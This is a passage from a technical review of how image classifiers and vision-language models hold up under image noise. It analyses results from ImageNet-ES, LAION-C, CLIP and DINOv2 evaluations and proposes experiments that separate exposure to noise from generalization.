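The first five networks are within 2 points of each other in clean accuracy but spread over 30 points with automatic exposure. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C gives a similar pattern, although here nobody altered the photographs after taking them. Fitting a line on the probit scale to these seven networks gives an R² of 0.39 for automatic exposure, 0.46 for all manual settings and 0.80 for the best setting. Adding the other four networks, which have higher clean accuracy, raises these values to 0.78, 0.84 and 0.95. The residual spread hardly changes, staying at about 0.20 for automatic exposure, 0.10 for all settings and 0.05 for the best one. Clean accuracy thus predicts accuracy well on good photographs of the screen but poorly on bad ones.

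Accuracy under ImageNet-C noise may predict accuracy on ImageNet-ES better than clean accuracy does. Three of the networks have counterparts in Hendrycks and colleagues' table: the ordinary ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix. Their Gaussian noise accuracies of 29%, 35% and 59% rank them in the same order as their ImageNet-ES accuracies, both with automatic exposure and over all settings, while clean accuracy puts ResNet-152 first. But three networks are weak evidence, and average error over all of ImageNet-C gives the same ranking, so the result may not be specific to noise.

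Much of the damage in ImageNet-ES comes from over- or underexposure rather than noise. The brightness of a photograph is proportional to ISO and exposure time and inversely proportional to the square of the aperture number. Brightness varies by a factor of 64 × 250 × 10, or about 160,000, between the darkest and brightest manual settings, so many of the pictures must be almost black or almost white. At the five worst settings with the lamps on, the ResNet-50 scored 4.5%. Baek, Park and colleagues don't separate the results by ISO in their main comparisons, and an average over such extremes provides little evidence about the effect of speckle.

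The later datasets vary the lighting more. *Measurement Plasticity* describes the successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, as photographs of printed pictures rather than of pictures on a glowing screen.

ImageNet-ES Diverse, from *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), contains 192,000 photographs taken under six lighting conditions. Like ImageNet-ES, it combines three ISO values with three shutter speeds and three apertures, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). The photographs are of printed pictures, which reflect the light of the room as ordinary objects do. This removes one weakness that Baek, Park and colleagues had named in their own design.

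Another approach is to make the synthetic noise more like a camera's. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces RAW-Bench, which applies sensor noise, blur, weather and lighting changes to raw camera data, before the processing that turns it into an ordinary picture. It tests object detection and segmentation on the PASCAL RAW and iPhone XS Max datasets. The shift is still synthetic, but the noise passes through the later processing steps as real noise would.

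### Two readings

Robustness to noise may be a separate skill with little bearing on natural shifts. The flat results on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet support this, as does the speckle-trained network, which gains 26 points under noise and almost nothing on ImageNet-R. Another reading is that robustness to noise matters wherever a natural shift degrades the pixels. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Accuracy on synthetic blur predicts accuracy on real blur, training on noise or JPEG compression helps on YTBB-Robust frames, and accuracy varies widely between networks on badly exposed photographs.

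The two readings agree about new photographs of normal quality, where the evidence is strong. They disagree about noisy photographs, where the second reading is more plausible but has not been tested directly. Even if the second reading is right, robustness to the benchmark's noise may not be the kind needed for camera images. Cameras usually reduce noise before they save a picture, which leaves correlations between neighbouring pixels. Light JPEG compression produces similar correlations, and these were enough to undo most of the benefit of Ford and colleagues' noise training.

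ImageNet-ES already contains the photographs needed for a direct test. A picture taken at ISO 250, 1/4 of a second and f/16 has nearly the same brightness as one taken at ISO 16,000, 1/1000 of a second and f/9, but the second gathers about 1/79 of the light. Its shot noise is therefore about nine times as strong relative to the signal. One could measure how much accuracy each network in a pool with nearly equal clean accuracy loses between these two settings, and check whether accuracy on ImageNet-C's noise predicts the loss better than accuracy on its blur or fog.

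## Noise robustness of models trained on web-scale data

ImageNet photographs are mostly clean, so a network trained only on them first encounters strong noise during testing. Many current image models train instead on hundreds of millions or billions of web images that nobody has checked individually. If enough of those images are noisy, noise is no longer a distribution shift for these models, and a high score on the noise corruptions is weak evidence that they can handle unfamiliar corruptions.

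Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for models trained on web-scale data. They compare the benchmark with LAION, an open collection of web pictures and captions that many groups use for training. In the abstract, they give blur and JPEG compression as examples of damage that web pictures already contain. In the introduction, they make the same claim about noise, which is harder to support.

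### The evidence for noise in web pictures

Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage in all four corruption families, including noise. They then compared models on ImageNet-C and on LAION-C, a new benchmark of artificial distortions, with the same 16 broad categories in both. Scores on ImageNet-C levelled off, while scores on LAION-C varied widely. Li and colleagues infer that LAION-C is less familiar to the models. Finally, they measured how far each benchmark is from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance,

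FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features that a network, in this case CLIP, computes for each set of pictures. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

The search shows that LAION contains some noisy pictures, but not how many or how noisy they are. Searching for "noise" probably also favours pictures whose captions mention it over ordinary grainy photographs. Even a small number could matter, since Mintun and colleagues found that networks stayed accurate on impulse noise until almost none of the training mixture contained it.

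The strength of the noise is a bigger problem for the argument, because shrinking a photograph removes much of its noise. Reducing a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 averages over blocks of about 18 by 18 pixels, which divides the standard deviation of independent noise by about 18. A standard deviation of 0.2 falls to 0.011, far below the 0.08 of Gaussian noise at severity 1 in ImageNet-C. Real camera noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so it shrinks less than this, and pictures that were already small keep their noise. Strong noise should still be rare among training pictures at the network's input size, whereas wide blur survives shrinking much better.

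The scores are averages over all corruptions, and noise makes up only a fifth of ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues set LAION-C's strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing, which lowers scores whether or not the distortion is familiar.

The two distances cover whole benchmarks too, and the 40 includes any difference between LAION and clean ImageNet photographs. Because the distances are measured with CLIP, a corruption that barely changes CLIP's features will also give a small distance, even if no picture in LAION has that corruption. A small distance could therefore mean either that the noise is familiar from LAION or that CLIP is insensitive to it.

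### LAION-C and human observers

Li and colleagues designed the six distortions in LAION-C to be rare even on the web. Mosaic rebuilds a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and the vertical lines distortion redraws it as short bent strokes. Glitched shifts parts of the picture and its colour channels sideways. Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares, while geometric shapes and stickers cover much of the object. The benchmark applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 pictures in each of 16 categories, giving about 131,000 images.

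Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and they also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. Nineteen people classified 600 pictures each in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest average.

| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
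|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

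The best models beat people by a wide margin when shapes or stickers cover the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models use background pixels that people ignore. Models and people also make different mistakes. Their agreement was at most about 0.45 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same pictures.

This is good evidence that large models can cope with distortions they have probably never seen. But none of the six distortions in LAION-C resembles sensor noise, so the benchmark doesn't test how the same models would handle an unfamiliar kind of noise.

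Training on web data does not guarantee a better score on LAION-C. A vision transformer trained on LAION and then on ImageNet-12K has 85.4% clean accuracy and scores 36.4% on LAION-C. A transformer of similar size trained on ImageNet-21K without web data has 85.5% clean accuracy and scores 47.1%. The two models also differ in input resolution and patch size (the size of the squares a transformer cuts an image into), so the gap has several possible causes.

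Exposure to distortions during training raises scores. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large LAION-trained transformer on 336,000 images with the six LAION-C distortions, and its average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 57% to 88%.

### Shot noise scores for CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised networks

In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) report the accuracy of 13 networks under ImageNet-C's shot noise, without naming a severity. Some results differ widely. DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without labels or captions, scored 73.5%, while a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned web images scored 44.1%.

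Singh and colleagues tested the networks in different ways. CLIP classified pictures "zero-shot", by comparing each picture with a text description of every category, without training on ImageNet labels. For DINOv2, MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures) and MoCo v3 (which learns to match altered copies of the same picture), they trained a linear classifier on clean ImageNet pictures. The supervised networks learned the ImageNet categories directly. Each score therefore depends on both the network and the classification method, and CLIP's zero-shot method gives lower clean accuracy.

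A line fitted on the probit scale to the nine networks trained on real images shows how much clean accuracy explains, and the table lists its predictions. The fit excludes SynCLR and SynCLIP, which learned from generated images.

| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Predicted from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 85.5% | 72.3% | 74% |
| DeiT, supervised | 84.6% | 75.4% | 72% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 73.5% | 72% |
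| Swin-B, supervised | 83.1% | 66.3% | 69% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 80.1% | 56.3% | 62% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 76.8% | 58.0% | 55% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 57.1% | 55% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 68.3% | 44.1% | 40% |
| MAE | 67.6% | 34.5% | 39% |
| SynCLR | 80.5% | 43.2% | 63% |
| SynCLIP, zero-shot | 55.1% | 19.9% | 21% |

The line has an R² of 0.93, and the rank correlation between clean and noisy accuracy is 0.90. The line predicts a gap of 32 points between DINOv2 and CLIP, and the actual gap is 29. The large differences on shot noise therefore mostly reflect differences in clean accuracy, and neither network is unusually robust or fragile given its clean accuracy.

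These nine networks cover a wide range of clean accuracy, which raises R². Within a narrow range, clean accuracy predicts the ranking under noise less reliably. For example, ResNet-50 is more accurate than ViT-B and MoCo v3 on clean images but less accurate under noise. Because the nine networks differ in design, training data and test method, the fitted line is a rough summary rather than a trend for any one family.

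### Gaussian noise across 1,174 networks

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) measured the ImageNet accuracy of all 1,174 pretrained networks in a public library, with and without added Gaussian noise, and compared each network's rank under the two conditions. The table shows eight sets of weights for one design, a base-sized vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. All eight were last trained on ImageNet.

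| Earlier training | Clean | Noisy | Clean rank | Noisy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12K | 86.2% | 71.2% | 114 | 189 |
| CLIP by OpenAI, then ImageNet-12K | 85.9% | 70.8% | 135 | 209 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B | 85.5% | 67.9% | 168 | 311 |
| CLIP by OpenAI | 85.3% | 67.1% | 182 | 340 |
| ImageNet-21K, second AugReg recipe | 85.1% | 74.5% | 203 | 96 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg recipe | 84.5% | 71.2% | 257 | 192 |
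| ImageNet-21K, original recipe | 81.8% | 60.9% | 603 | 513 |
| None (ImageNet only), AugReg recipe | 79.2% | 62.2% | 862 | 487 |

The four networks that started as CLIP models have the highest clean accuracy of the eight. The most accurate network under noise is a supervised one that ranks fifth on clean images. The rank correlation between clean and noisy accuracy is only 0.52.

Many of the other transformers that Kim, Kawano and colleagues list show the same scatter. Thirteen of them have clean accuracies between 84.2% and 86.2%, but their accuracy under noise ranges from 54.9% to 76.6%. This spread is about half that of the CIFAR-10 networks under Gaussian noise. The comparison is loose because the noise and the images differ, and because the listed networks were chosen to illustrate particular design choices, not sampled at random.

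Part of the scatter comes from input resolution. In eight of ten pairs of transformers that differed only in resolution, the version with 224-pixel-wide inputs was more accurate under noise than the 384-pixel version, although the larger input always gave higher clean accuracy. One tiny transformer scored 40.3% under noise at the smaller size and 30.5% at the larger. Kim, Kawano and colleagues attribute this to the averaging that happens when images are shrunk. When an image is filtered and shrunk by a factor s, the noise energy per output pixel is at most a constant times 1/s². Going from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about a third of the energy.

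They make the same argument for patch size, since a patch twice as wide averages over four times as many pixels. But in their table, larger patches improved rank, not accuracy. The base transformer trained only on ImageNet scored 62.2% under noise with 16-pixel patches and 58.4% with 32-pixel patches. The 32-pixel network climbed 506 places because it started much lower, at 74.9% clean accuracy. A network near the bottom of a list has more room to rise, so change in rank is a poor substitute for accuracy.

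### CLIP's input scaling

The same study traces much of CLIP's weakness under noise to its preprocessing. Before a picture enters a network, a program subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation σ. For CLIP, σ is about 0.26 to 0.28. For many supervised transformers it is 0.5. Dividing by a smaller number makes the input larger, noise included, and Kim, Kawano and colleagues derive the bound

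‖F(x + η) − F(x)‖ ≤ (L / σ_min)·‖η‖,

where F is the whole pipeline, η the noise, σ_min the smallest of the three standard deviations, and L a limit on how strongly the network reacts to its scaled input. The bound is 0.5/0.261 = 1.91 times larger with CLIP's constants.

This is a weak explanation on its own. The division enlarges the image and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and a network could learn smaller weights to compensate. The bound also limits only the worst case.

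The experiment is more convincing. Kim, Kawano and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on photographs of cat and dog breeds with each set of constants, then tested them under Gaussian noise. In the six models initialized from CLIP, using σ = 0.5 raised noisy accuracy by 7 to 22 points and changed clean accuracy by about 2 points at most. In two supervised AugReg transformers, it raised noisy accuracy by 1 point or less.

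Even with the better constants, the CLIP networks scored 76% to 87% under noise, compared with 89% for the supervised transformer trained on ImageNet alone and 93% for the one trained on ImageNet-21K. The supervised networks were trained on far fewer pictures, and any noise in CLIP's web pictures did not give it an advantage over them.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because the AugReg recipe combines augmentation and regularization, and either could improve robustness to noise. Fine-tuning on clean images may also have reduced any robustness that CLIP had learned from web data.

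### Noise in frozen encoders and multimodal models

In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) ran CLIP on all 19 corruptions at all five severities. Their benchmark tests ways of editing a network's features, for which they needed corruptions that reliably lower accuracy. They trained small classifiers on frozen features to separate ten very different categories, such as tractor, goldfish and pizza, with 50 test pictures per category.

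In a study by Zaigrajew and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise. Only these two corruptions caused a consistent drop across the networks in the study, which also included DINOv2 and SigLIP, a Google network similar to CLIP. Other corruptions can still be harmful, and Zaigrajew and colleagues also use glass blur as a damaging corruption for SigLIP.

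Their result conflicts with the idea that noise has become familiar to web-trained networks, at least at severity 4. The two types of noise lowered accuracy more consistently than any other corruption, even on a task with ten easy categories. But a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the noise was unfamiliar, since strong noise also destroys information.

Their editing experiment also shows what noise does to SigLIP's features. Simple linear classifiers could tell from the features whether a picture had shot noise, almost without error. Zaigrajew and colleagues then removed the direction v that marks the noise from each feature vector h,

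h̄ = h − (vᵀh)·v,

and measured what share of the lost accuracy remained lost. The best of their methods for finding v left 93% of the loss in place. Noise therefore changes SigLIP's features in a way that is easy to detect but does much more than add a constant offset. In networks with batch normalization, by contrast, updating the stored statistics recovered much of the loss.

Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, usually take their visual input from a network trained on web-scale data, so they probably inherit some of its weakness to noise. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes MMRobust-Bench, a benchmark that applies 14 corruptions to seven multimodal tests and found only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. Clean accuracy may still predict corrupted accuracy. If robustness means the share of clean accuracy a model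 keeps under corruption, two models can be equally robust, and the one with higher clean accuracy will also have higher corrupted accuracy.

The same review describes work by Bao and colleagues, who found that as corruption becomes more severe, CLIP's features for different categories move closer together and the spread within each category shrinks. In Miller and colleagues' linear model, accuracy falls only if the categories approach each other faster than their spread shrinks.

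Results for noise alone are scarce. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both old by 2026 standards, on only ten ImageNet-C images per category, as a rough estimate. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise in its tests of CLIP variants, but its main scores combine many corruptions. The design would suit a study of noise well because OpenAI trained all the variants on the same data, so any difference between them under noise would have to come from something else.

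*Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) adds Gaussian noise, or salt-and-pepper noise on 1% to 50% of the pixels, to the input of multimodal models. Every method gets the same noisy image, so the results compare methods fairly but do not rank models. The strongest salt-and-pepper setting also goes well beyond the impulse noise in ImageNet-C. Without Gaussian, shot and impulse scores for one large set of current multimodal models, it is unclear whether clean accuracy ranks them correctly under noise. The results for vision encoders suggest that clean accuracy would separate weak models from strong ones but not the strong ones from each other.

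### Generalization or exposure

A web-trained model may score well on the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C because it learned features that are robust to noise in general, or because it saw similar noise in training. The score alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

Singh and colleagues' study comes closest to testing the effect of exposure. They suggest that networks trained on real pictures are more robust than those trained on generated pictures because only real pictures contain common corruptions. SynCLR, which was trained on generated pictures, fits this idea. It has about the same clean accuracy as the supervised ResNet-50, but under shot noise it scores 13 points lower than the ResNet-50 and 20 points lower than the line predicts.

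The result is similar for CLIP models. One trained on 64 million real pictures and one trained on 371 million generated pictures both had 55% clean accuracy, but under ImageNet-C corruptions the first kept 44% of that accuracy and the second 31%. Models trained on a mixture of real and generated pictures did about as well as those trained only on real pictures, as one would expect if a limited number of corrupted examples is enough for robustness.

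Generated pictures differ from photographs in more than their lack of noise. Singh and colleagues note that image generators leave artifacts at high frequencies, where noise is most damaging, and that generated pictures may have less varied textures. Their explanation also doesn't fit every network. A supervised transformer trained on generated pictures had 51% clean accuracy and 29% accuracy under shot noise, compared with the 17% predicted by extending the line down to that clean accuracy.

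A direct experiment would change only the noise in the training set:

1. Estimate the noise in every training picture at the size the network sees, for example from small differences between neighbouring pixels in smooth areas.
2. Train one model on only the pictures with little noise, and a second on equally many pictures drawn at random.
3. Repeat both runs several times, because equally accurate networks can differ widely under noise.
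4. Compare the models at equal clean accuracy on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, with fog as a control.

If exposure to noisy training images explains the robustness, the filtered models should lose accuracy under noise but not under fog. If their accuracy under noise stays the same, they must have learned to handle noise from clean images.

Researchers filter web data for reasons other than image noise. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that using an existing CLIP model to filter out pictures that match their captions badly can improve robustness. Such a filter may also remove some speckled pictures, since heavy noise probably weakens the match, but that makes its effect on noise robustness harder to interpret. Li and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that the usual test sets for artistic styles overlap with LAION-400M. None of these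 studies filtered out speckled pictures and retrained a model, and that experiment appears not to have been done.

A cheaper experiment would start from generated pictures, which contain little camera noise. One could train several CLIP models on the same generated pictures, with noise added to 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of them, and measure how much noise it takes to close the gap in noise robustness to models trained on real pictures. Estimating the noise in a random sample of LAION's pictures could then show whether LAION contains that much, without any training.
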